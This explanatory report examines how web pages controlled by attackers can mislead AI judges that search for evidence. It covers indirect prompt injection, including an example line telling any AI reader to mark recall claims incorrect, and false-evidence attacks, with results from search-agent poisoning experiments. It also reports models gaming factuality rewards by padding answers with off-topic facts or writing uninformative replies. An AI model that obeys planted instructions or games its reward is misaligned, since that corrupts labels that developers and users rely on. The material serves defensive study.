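# How attacker-controlled web pages mislead AI judges that search for evidence

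## AI judges that search the web, and how a page can mislead them

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Developers use AI judges because people are too slow and expensive to check thousands of answers. Some judges work from the answer alone. Others, called retrieval-augmented judges, first search the web or read documents that the developer supplies, then decide whether the answer is true or supported. Searching makes a judge better informed, but it also gives anyone who controls a page the judge reads some influence over the score.

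### What a judge does and where its scores go

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature on AI judges, represents a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C). X_n is the set of n answers being evaluated, and C is the context, which includes the instructions, the scoring criteria and sometimes worked examples. P_θ is the language model with its trained parameters θ. R is the result, which is a score or a label such as "correct" for one answer, a preference between two, or a ranking of more than two. When a judge searches the web, the pages it finds are added to C alongside the instructions, which causes most of the problems.

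The most familiar use of a judge's verdicts is evaluating models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes a grading model with web access that looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. For open-ended factual questions, OpenAI used its earlier model o3, which listed the factual claims in each answer and then browsed the web to mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also used a grading model with web access for GPT-5.2, according to that model's system card. A wrong verdict in these evaluations distorts a published number that outsiders rely on to compare models.

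Judges also produce preference datasets. An AI judge whose scores become training data is called an AI labeler. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better of two, and the developer stores the pair with the judge's choice. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the developer trains a reward model (a second network that predicts such choices) and then trains the main model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. *FairJudge* (2026) gives UltraFeedback as an example of a large dataset of AI feedback. Preference labels usually record which answer is more helpful or better written, but they can also record which is more accurate. For one baseline, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each prompt, checked the claims in each against stored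 web documents, and paired the two answers of similar length that differed most in their percentage of correct claims.

The main method of Chen and colleagues uses the judge's scores as rewards during training. For each new answer, or rollout, that the model produces, a retriever fetches passages from web documents, and another language model checks whether the passages contradict the answer. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the check finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, and the training algorithm makes answers that got a 1 more likely. No person reads the verdicts while the training loop runs.

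### Why judges need search

A judge without search can use only what it retained from training. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, write that this knowledge usually has gaps on recent events, rare entities and specialised domains. They add that a judge can also give a confident, wrong verdict on a subject that its training did cover, and that in both cases nothing in the output marks the verdict as unreliable. A judge can rely on a reference answer when one exists, but Badshah and colleagues are concerned with the many cases where none does, either because experts would be too expensive or because the questions come from real use and nobody has collected answers.

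Their own system first has the judge decide from memory. If the judge's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system queries a search engine, adds the titles, snippets and URLs of the top results to the judge's prompt, and asks for a second verdict. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains. Skipping the search for confident verdicts saves money. But it also means the judge sees web results only on the questions where it was least sure, so it has little knowledge of its own to weigh against a misleading page.

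### Factuality and grounding

Judges that read documents may check an answer's factuality or its grounding, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. Factuality is whether the answer's claims are true, as checked against outside evidence. Grounding is whether a particular set of documents supports the answer.

Suppose a fictional company, Ostrell, recalled its K2 kettle in March 2026 because the handle could come loose. A user asks a model whether the K2 is safe, and the answer mentions the recall. The claim passes on factuality because it is true. Another user uploads a 2025 buyer's guide and asks for a summary of its K2 entry, and the model mentions the recall again. The claim is still true, but it fails on grounding because the guide predates the recall and doesn't mention it. If the guide gives the wrong capacity for the kettle, a summary that repeats the error is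 grounded but false.

Benchmarks test factual recall and grounding in a supplied text separately. The test suite in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, includes SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that the model must answer from memory, without tools or documents. It also includes FACTS Grounding, which supplies up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of medical, legal or other text and uses three AI judges to decide whether the answer stays within it. Grounding judges often assess an answer in small pieces. *MedRiskEval* (2025) used the medical part of the FACTS data and had a judge mark each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needed. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) counts a claim as grounded only if the reference text directly supports it, but allows paraphrases and reasonable inferences.

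When a judge searches the web, factuality and grounding become harder to tell apart. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says that factuality metrics measure agreement with real-world facts, not just consistency with the prompt. But a search engine can only return pages, so Chen and colleagues define factual correctness as consistency with reliable sources and call their reward a proxy for actual correctness. In practice, a factuality judge that searches checks whether a claim is grounded in the pages it found, and the developer treats the result as a measure of truth.

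That substitution can go wrong in either direction. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which uses Wikipedia pages as its standard of truth, acknowledges that a model can make correct claims those pages don't support. Pages can also support false claims. Often this is an honest mistake, but an attacker can also mislead the judge deliberately with a planted page, which is a web page, or part of one, that the attacker controls and wants the judge to retrieve.

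### One claim, from answer to label

Suppose a model in training is asked whether a kettle, the Ostrell K2, is safe to use, and its answer includes the sentence "Ostrell recalled the K2 in March 2026 because its handle could come loose."

The judge, or a separate model call before it, picks this sentence as a claim that evidence could confirm or refute. (Some judges skip this step and check the whole answer at once.) The system then turns the claim into a search query, perhaps "Ostrell K2 recall March 2026", and the search engine returns a ranked list: the safety regulator's notice, a news story, a shop's product page, and a forum thread. The system keeps only the top-k passages, meaning the k passages that the retriever ranks highest. With k set to 3, it discards the forum thread.

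Next, the verifier, a model call, compares the claim with all three passages together and returns a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence". Here the notice and the news story both report the recall, and the shop's page does not mention it, so the verdict is "supported".

Finally, the system converts its verdicts into a label, the score or preference it records. Suppose the answer contained five claims, and the verifier found support for four and no evidence for or against the fifth. A system that uses the share of supported claims would record 0.8. Under the contradiction rule of Chen and colleagues, the same answer would score 1 because no passage contradicts it, but it would score 0 if a single passage contradicted the fifth claim.

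Everything the judge does after choosing a claim and a query depends on which pages the search returns and what they contain. The label doesn't include this information, so a developer who sees only ones and zeros cannot tell whether a verdict rests on the regulator's notice or on a week-old page selling kettles.

### Instructions and false evidence

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks on language models by how the hostile text reaches the model and by whether it contains instructions or information. In a direct attack, the user types the text into the prompt, while in an indirect attack, someone leaves it in a document for the model to find. Attacks through planted web pages are always indirect, so under this classification they differ only in whether the page contains instructions or information.

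In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term for malicious instructions in third-party content that are meant to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. In the kettle case, the attacker might own a page of kettle reviews and add a line asking any AI system that reads it to mark every claim about an Ostrell recall as incorrect. The line offers no evidence about the kettle, but if the attack works, the verifier returns "contradicted" because it treated the line as a command from its operator. This is possible because C puts the operator's instructions and the attacker's page into one prompt as text, and the model has to work out which of them has authority.

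A false-evidence attack misleads through what the page asserts, without giving the verifier any orders, which is why Schlichtkrull also calls it an attack by content. For the kettle, the attacker could set up a tidy product-safety site with an article claiming that Ostrell has never recalled a kettle and that the March notice concerned another company's product with a similar name. The verifier would compare the claim with the article, find a contradiction, and reach the wrong verdict despite following its instructions correctly.

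The two call for different defences. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text could catch the review page but would find nothing on the safety site. Schlichtkrull argues that the wording of a claim generally does not reveal whether it is true, so a reader has to look for other evidence or ask who is behind the page. He was writing about agents that act for users, for example by booking flights, but his argument seems to fit judges at least as well. An operator could forbid a flight-booking agent to change its task because of anything on a web page, but cannot forbid a retrieval-augmented judge to change its verdict because of what it retrieves, since the purpose of the search is to inform the verdict.

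False evidence also overlaps with ordinary misinformation. Schlichtkrull points out that the internet already contains a great deal of propaganda, scams and clickbait written to fool people. Some of it may also mislead AI judges that its writers didn't know existed.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this threat model controls a page, which may be a whole site or a review, comment or wiki entry on somebody else's site. They choose the text and layout and can edit both later. They do not control the search engine, the other pages in the top-k, the judge or the answer under evaluation. Planted pages therefore differ from attacks that put hostile text inside a candidate answer to make the judge select it.

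The attacker usually cannot see which model does the judging, what its prompt contains, which queries it sends or what scores it gives, but some of this information is public. OpenAI printed its exact grading prompts in an appendix to the GPT-5 card. Chen and colleagues named their verifier model and the source of their training prompts, and reported how many passages the verifier reads for each answer. An attacker who reads such documents can build a rough copy of the judge and practise on it, but will rarely get feedback from the real one. Someone who tricks a shopping assistant into making a payment sees the money arrive, whereas someone who targets a judge may never learn whether it retrieved the page. Attackers also cannot control when a page is fetched. Chen and colleagues fetched their web pages once, before training, and stored them in an evidence cache, so later edits to those pages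 would have had no effect.

Within those limits an attacker can have three goals, and the kettle serves for each.

One aim of an attacker is to get a false claim accepted. For example, a model answers that Ostrell has never recalled a kettle, a planted article supports the claim, and the verifier returns "supported". The planted article normally has to outweigh or crowd out the regulator's recall notice, because the verifier may read both.

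An attacker can also get a true claim rejected. The answer reports the recall correctly, but the planted article leads the verifier to label the claim "contradicted". The difficulty depends on the scoring rule. If one contradiction anywhere in the answer reduces the reward to 0, as in Chen and colleagues' rule, a single page may be enough, even if the remaining passages are accurate.

The attacker's least obvious goal is to keep the judge from deciding. The attacker only has to create doubt, for instance with an article claiming that two different kettles are called K2 and that nobody has established which one the notice covers. The verifier then returns "not enough evidence", and in Badshah and colleagues' system the judge would abstain. They describe abstentions as cases for human review, but say in a footnote that they did not implement this review and that these cases are left out of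 the automated evaluation. The recall claim would therefore count neither for nor against the model. In other systems, the answer would lose a point if only supported claims earn credit, and lose nothing if only contradictions are penalised. An attacker who cannot see the scoring rule does not know which of these outcomes to expect.

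## How search results become a factuality label

The kettle example used one query and three passages. Real systems differ in how many queries they send for each claim, how much of each page the verifier reads, and whether they run a new search for every answer or reuse pages from an evidence cache. Those choices determine how much text from the open web reaches the judge, and at which step.

### One fact at a time

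Researchers built the earliest of these systems to evaluate long answers such as biographies, which often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text would reveal little. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a Wikipedia page. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also splits the answer into facts but checks them using Google Search instead.

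*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAFE checks an answer. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It then discards facts that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a search query and SAFE takes the top three Google results, repeating this five times by default. SAFE uses only the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link, and a final model call decides whether they support the fact.

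Before the search, the model's input is only the answer and the operator's prompts. The search adds up to fifteen snippets per fact, and these are the only text from the open web. SAFE never opens the pages, so a planted page can affect the verdict only if its false claim appears in the snippet that Google shows.

Snippets can also mislead a judge when no attacker is involved. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an answer correctly states that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. All five of SAFE's searches returned the same snippet, which gave a total of "75 wins & 50 nominations" and mentioned the Academy Awards right after. The verifier took 50 to be the number of Academy Award nominations and rejected the true claim.

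BAFE, the alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose, first uses a model to compare each atomic fact with a retrieved Wikipedia page, and accepts any fact that the page supports. It then searches Google once for each unsupported fact. The verifier reads the titles and snippets of the top five results, so BAFE, like SAFE, doesn't open the web pages themselves. For the *City of God* claim, the five results came from IMDb, Filmaffinity, Wikipedia, the trade magazine Screen Daily and a volunteer-written wiki on Fandom.

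This order limits what an attacker can do. If Wikipedia supports a claim, BAFE never searches Google for it, so a planted page elsewhere on the web cannot get the claim rejected. But Wikipedia usually fails to support false claims, so BAFE usually sends them to Google, where a single planted snippet might get them accepted.

To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 atomic facts from 18 model-written biographies. BAFE agreed with the majority of the annotators on 89.31% of the facts, SAFE on 84.48% and FActScore on 69.97%. BAFE needed about 7 minutes and 7 cents per answer, and SAFE needed almost 29 minutes and 49 cents when its steps ran one after another. The sample is small, and biographies probably favor a method that starts with Wikipedia, because the task's creators picked the people from Wikipedia.

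### Searching again after reading

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that checks short answers to factual questions and uses the results of each search to choose the next. In the first round, a model writes a query from the question alone, so it doesn't assume that the answer is correct. Serper, a service that returns Google results to programs, supplies up to three results, each with a title, a snippet and a URL. One model call summarises the results. Another, called reflection, compares the summary with the answer, records whether it supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and notes what is missing. SAGE adds the query, summary and reflection to a running memory, which the model uses to write the next query. After three rounds, a final call reads the question, the answer and the whole memory and returns true or false with an explanation.

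The final call in SAGE receives summaries and reflections written by other model calls, not raw snippets, so an attacker's text must still be misleading after it is paraphrased to affect the verdict. But the text also has more chances to influence the result, because a page that SAGE retrieves in the first round shapes the memory, and the memory shapes the next two queries. One misleading result could therefore steer the rest of the search.

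Repeated searching improves accuracy considerably when nobody is attacking. Badshah and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o-mini both answered and judged, kappa on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, was 0.38 without search, 0.65 with one plain search, 0.74 after one full round of SAGE and 0.91 after three. On HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several documents, kappa rose less, from 0.38 to 0.70. A fourth round made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant text accumulated.

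With the same judge and prompts, changing the search engine also lowered kappa on AmbigQA, from 0.91 with Serper to 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE doesn't model how credible a source is. If several sources agree on a false or outdated claim, the judge has no way to discount them.

### Wikipedia in place of Google

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) needed many factuality labels, for training rather than evaluation. It kept SAFE's general workflow but replaced Google with a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia containing 33 million passages. For each atomic statement, GPT-3.5 writes a query and a retriever returns the three closest passages. The system can search a second time with access to the first passages. GPT-3.5 then marks the statement "Supported" or "Not Supported".

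Huang and Chen made the change to save money and to keep the search under their control. It also removes the live web from the pipeline, so an attacker would have to put the false text in Wikipedia before the snapshot date, and the text would have to stay there until the snapshot was taken. But a judge that reads a 2021 copy of Wikipedia would find no support for the Ostrell recall of 2026, however many newspapers reported it. Huang and Chen state that their label records whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Even so, their counts correlated fairly well with those of SAFE, at 0.93 for supported statements and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

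The labels are used to train the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from examples marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers. FactAlign labels whole responses, using a score that combines accuracy with the amount of information, and also labels single sentences. A sentence is labelled good only if the verifier found support for every statement in it, so a single "Not Supported" verdict makes the sentence an example of what to avoid. Huang and Chen sampled and labelled new responses from the updated model before each of three rounds of training.

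### A reward that searches Google during training

Online reinforcement learning is more demanding than FactAlign's rounds because the system must score each rollout before training can continue. Two groups designed factuality rewards for this setting at about the same time. Xilun Chen's group at Meta based its reward on VeriScore, and Tong Chen's group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built the contradiction rule from the kettle example.

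VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, resembles SAFE but extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It searches Google for each claim and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original needed about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran the extraction, searches and verification in parallel and brought the average below five seconds. Their reward for a response y to a question x is:

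R(y|x) = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · 1(y_ans ≻ y_ref)

The model has to write its reasoning and its answer inside fixed markers. If it breaks this format, the reward is −1 instead of the formula's value. In the formula, y_ans is the answer part of the response, T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from it, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds supported. The first term, F/(T + 1), is close to the share of supported claims, and the added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term, log(1 + F), rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. In the third term, y_ref is a reference answer from the base model, meaning the model before this training. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if an AI judge prefers y_ans to y_ref, and 0 if it does not. The weights of the second and third terms are λ and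 μ.

For their main model, the group set λ to 0, which switches off the detail term, and μ to 0.1. The kettle answer, with four of its five claims supported, scores 4/6, or about 0.67, on the first term, and 0.77 in total if the judge prefers it to the reference. Even with λ at 0, the formula mildly favours longer answers, since an answer with one claim, also supported, scores 0.5, while one with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

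Text from the open web enters this reward only through F. The model that extracts claims receives only the answer, and the judge that compares the two answers does not search. F depends on live Google results, which the system fetches through Serper for each claim in each rollout. A page that appears halfway through a training run could therefore affect the rest of the run, which is impossible with a fixed snapshot.

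Xilun Chen and colleagues added the preference term because the model had learned to exploit simpler versions of the reward. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then offered to describe immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it. When the group rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7% on average across six benchmarks, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answers to the base model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term with a small weight raised the share to 74.5% but lowered this win rate to 36.9%. When the preference term replaced the detail term, 68.1% of claims had support, the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%, and the win rate was 54.4%.

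Automatic evaluators measured these gains. The group did no human validation because checking long answers by hand is expensive, and it listed this as a limitation. It used different models for evaluation than for training, which guards against a model that has only learned the quirks of one verifier. This gives less protection against bad evidence, because the original VeriScore, which produced the final scores, also relies on Google. If the training and evaluation searches returned the same false page, the evaluation would count the resulting error as correct.

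### A reward from cached pages

The binary retrieval-augmented reward of October 2025 moves web search out of the training loop. Tong Chen and colleagues started with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select the prompts that call for checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using the response in the dataset as the query. They downloaded up to ten of the resulting pages, extracted the text with a fixed set of rules, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages. Each remaining prompt's pages form its evidence cache.

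During training, the model writes eight rollouts per prompt. For each one, the system splits the cached pages into chunks of 512 tokens and ranks them with BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the rollout itself. The top eight chunks, about 4,000 tokens at most, go to the verifier, Qwen3-32B, together with the prompt and the complete response. The verifier doesn't split the response into claims. It reads everything in one pass and returns a short explanation with a score:

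r(x, y) = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between (x, y) and C(x, y), and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and C(x, y) is the set of eight chunks. Under the verifier's instructions, omitting information is not an error, and a statement absent from the documents still earns a 1 as long as nothing contradicts it. A response that the documents don't cover therefore passes. This is a reasonable way to tolerate poor retrieval, since irrelevant pages would otherwise lower every rollout's score.

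An attacker can show the verifier more text in this design than in SAFE, because the verifier reads long stretches of a page rather than a snippet of a sentence or two. The instructions also tell the verifier to read the search results to learn "the factual baseline". Tong Chen and colleagues describe the cached documents as reliable, but their steps for choosing them include no check on who runs a site. They require only that Google returned the page and that the prompt has at least three such pages. Using an older model's response as the search query could also add bias, because any false statement in that response would help Google find pages that repeat it.

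Tong Chen and colleagues measured hallucination in long answers as the percentage of claims that lack support in retrieved evidence, and in short answers as the percentage of wrong answers. On Qwen3-8B, the reward cut the long-answer rate from 61.9% to 37.5% and the short-answer rate from 60.6% to 27.6%. On Qwen3-4B, the rates fell from 66.2% to 37.7% and from 68.7% to 41.9%. Much of the gain comes from making fewer claims or declining to answer. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less famous subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time.

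Average scores on ten tests of general ability barely changed, from 61.6 before training to 62.2 after. This stability depended on a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

Tong Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward and found it less effective. The model's hallucination rates were 40.6% for long answers and 42.3% for short ones. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained with the binary reward scored 53.9. The comparison is probably not quite fair to Meta's design, because this baseline, as Tong Chen's group describes it, leaves out the preference term that Xilun Chen's group had added to prevent this kind of decline. The baseline also searched cached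 chunks rather than live Google.

An outside test was less favourable to both. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran the two rewards as baselines for their own method and scored the results with VeriScore's F1, which combines the share of supported claims with their number. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.51 to 67.95 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.10 with the binary one. Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 65.63 to 65.16 with the VeriScore reward and 65.76 with the binary one. Different metrics and training details may explain part of the gap, but it seems unwise to assume that either reward helps every model.

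Luo and colleagues propose another way to use search results in training. They run VeriScore on each step of a model's reasoning and label the step reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and unreliable otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps, and the model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. The verdicts determine which sentences the training text contains. If a planted page caused a step to fail, that step would be dropped from the answer or weakened, and no score would remain in the final text to show why.

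### Judges that read supplied documents

A pure grounding judge, like the ones in RankJudge and MedRiskEval, does no searching, so it sees text from the open web only if the documents it is given came from there. When it judges a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, those documents are the agent's own search results, so the judge reads web text that the agent retrieved.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a reward model meant to improve on rewards that check only the final answer or only whether a citation supports a claim. Of 256 logged answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a check on the final answer, 33.2% cited several URLs that traced back to the same underlying source, which the researchers call an evidence root.

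Their reward model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the cited answer, then judges the answer in up to six steps. It checks whether a core claim cites a relevant document, whether at least two cited sources support the claim, and whether those sources have independent origins. Next it looks for disagreement among the sources. If they agree, it checks that the answer doesn't claim more or less than they do. If they conflict, it checks that the answer attributes the disagreement to particular sources and then weighs their authority, recency and consistency. The judgment stops at the first failure, and the number of the failed step becomes the label y. An answer that passes every step gets y = 7. The reward is (y − 1)/6.

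Suppose an answer about the K2 recall cites the regulator's notice and a news story that only repeats the notice. Both sources support the claim, but they aren't independent, so the answer fails at the third step and earns 2/6, or about 0.33. If the answer also cited a second news outlet that had tested the kettle's handle itself, it would pass the third step.

Haochen Zhao and colleagues trained versions of this reward model on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using 17,477 examples of single steps. Real answers seldom reach the later steps, so the researchers rewrote answers and added documents to real search results where they needed a conflict or an independent source. The 4B model gave the exact label for 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. The researchers then used this model as the only reward for training an agent with frozen search results, so the agent could change its answer but not its searches.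 The mean label that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an independent judge, gave the agent's answers rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 afterwards.

Independence checks of this sort would make it harder to sway a verdict with ten copies of one article. But the researchers say the label measures grounding, not factual correctness. The system also calls the reward model once per step with the full set of sources, so an attacker whose page the agent retrieves gets up to six chances to influence the label.

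### Graders with web access at OpenAI

None of the papers above shows what a laboratory does with its commercial models, but OpenAI describes some of its own practice in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI used a grader to look for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, and had people independently assess the claims that the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. After examining the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people had. According to OpenAI's chart, the grader marked 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning model as incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier o3. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8%, compared with 22.0% for o3.

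The second grader is for open-ended factual questions. After o3 lists the claims in a response, OpenAI sends them in groups of ten, with the prompt and the response, to a copy of o3 that can browse. The ten claims share one context, so a page the grader opens for one claim presumably stays in that context while it judges the other nine.

OpenAI presents both graders as evaluations and does not describe either as a source of training rewards. In the same document, it states that it scored responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and used the score as a reward signal in training to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. That disclosure makes it somewhat more likely that the factuality graders were used only for measurement, though a company need not publish every reward it uses. The clearest public evidence of a large laboratory using live search in a training loop is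 the Meta paper, which describes a research run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The table sets out where each design gets its evidence and what happens to its label.

| Design | Evidence source | Live or cached | What the judge reads | Use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Google, five queries per fact | Live | Snippets of the top three results | Evaluation |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google query for unsupported facts | Live for Google | A Wikipedia page, then titles and snippets of the top five results | Evaluation |
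| SAGE | Google through Serper, three rounds | Live | Summaries of up to three titles and snippets per round | Evaluation |
| FactAlign | Wikipedia as of December 2021 | Cached | Top three passages per query | Training labels |
| VeriScore-based reward | Google through Serper | Live during training | Search results for each claim | Training reward |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | Up to ten Google pages per prompt | Cached before training | Eight 512-token chunks from the text of the pages | Training reward |
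| Reliability labels of Luo and colleagues | Search engine | Searched before training | Evidence for each claim in the reasoning | Training data |
| Cross-source grounding reward model | The search agent's own results | Frozen | The retrieved documents and details such as site and date | Training reward |
| GPT-5 factuality graders | The web | Live | What the grader finds by browsing | Evaluation |

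## How a planted page reaches the judge

A planted page can affect a verdict only if the judge reads it. Judges get their evidence from live search, from a cache the developer filled before training, from links in the answer they are scoring, or from documents supplied for a grounding check. The source determines what the attacker must predict or control and how early the page must be in place.

### Live search

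When a judge searches the live web, the attacker has to guess roughly what it will search for and get a page into the few results it keeps. In SAFE, SAGE and the VeriScore-based reward, a language model writes the queries, so their exact wording is hard to predict, but anyone who wants to influence verdicts on the Ostrell recall can assume that the query will name the kettle. The page has to be online and in the search engine's index when the query runs. An evaluation could run all its queries in a single afternoon, while a training run with live search can send them at any time until it ends.

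Unreliable pages appear in search results even when nobody is targeting an AI system. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those of ordinary users and classed 380 (4.3%) as coming from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. It also tested an agent on 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment.

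Their main experiment measured what happens once a bad page is among the search results. The group used AI models to write 300 test cases, each with a harmless question, a fake website and a harmful outcome the website might cause, such as a false claim in the answer. They added the fake site to five real Google results and gave them to search agents built on 17 models. The attack success rate was the share of runs in which an AI evaluator found the planned outcome in the agent's response. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 90.5% when the agent read the results of a single search, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a "deep research" setup that searches in several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.6% when it could choose its own searches.

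These agents write answers for users and are not judges. The rates are also based on selected cases, because Dong and colleagues kept only those in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already been misled. They describe the results as susceptibility in a simulation, not as an estimate of how often deployed systems fail. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent received fewer results, which probably matters for judges. A judge that keeps three snippets to save money may give each one more influence than a judge that keeps ten.

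SafeSearch added one fake site per question, but an attacker can publish several. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the SearchGEO test to compare such strategies. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question was run under six attacks and one clean condition, for 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

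The type of page made a large difference. Averaged over the 13 models, a single page that imitated an institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases. Three pages of different kinds that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the seemingly independent pages rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the pages within the ten results. If judges behave the same way, an attacker needs to get into the top-k results but doesn't need to rank first, and three cheap websites would help the attacker more than one page repeated three times.

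*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in shopping advice. Ten agents searched a collection of 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned ones. The poisoned pages came in three versions: plain assertions, assertions camouflaged by their context, and assertions that other pages appeared to confirm. The agents were worse at recognising bad evidence when other pages seemed to confirm it. Agents that ran their own searches gave better final recommendations than those that didn't, but were no better at recognising the bad evidence.

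SearchGEO doesn't test whether an attacker can get a planted page to rank in search results, which may be the hardest step. Yimeng Chen and colleagues assumed that the search engine would return the page and inserted it into stored Google results themselves. Their figures therefore measure only a page's effect after it ranks.

### A reporter's test

A planted page can rank easily if its subject is obscure. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes how he got them to tell people that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He says it took 20 minutes. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that he published an article on his personal site with an invented championship in South Dakota and a ranking that mixed real and made-up journalists. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's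 AI Overviews and AI Mode were repeating the ranking and citing his page. Anthropic's assistant treated the story as a possible joke and did not repeat it.

Infobae and the other outlets relay Germain's own account, so they count as one source. He also picked a subject with no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line. The test shows that one page can be enough where no other page covers the subject, but not that one page could displace a regulator's recall notice.

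Google has since responded with spam policies that cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026), which adds that a Cornell Tech paper shows why Google will struggle to enforce this at the source. Google calls the change a clarification of what it was already doing, according to a later BBC report relayed in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*. The BBC also found people using the trick to play down health problems linked to supplements and to influence what Google's AI says about retirement finances. A judge that reads ordinary Google results benefits from the policy only if Google also removes or demotes the planted page in those results.

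### Propaganda networks and gaps in coverage

Germain deliberately filled an empty topic, but researchers disagree about whether networks of propaganda sites do this on purpose and on a large scale. The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories. It argued that the network aimed to influence AI systems, since few people read its sites. An academic audit that year found such answers uncommon. They occurred mostly on narrow questions about which reliable outlets had published little, and the researchers attributed them to these gaps rather than to deliberate manipulation.

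The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns the publisher's motive and the other when a search engine returns the page. Germain's test had both a deliberate attacker and an empty topic. An empty topic can also mislead people when nobody seems to be targeting chatbots. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, the ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott (2026) describes thinking he had missed something major in his reporting, until he found a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from Google. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage business were the same as those of a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office.

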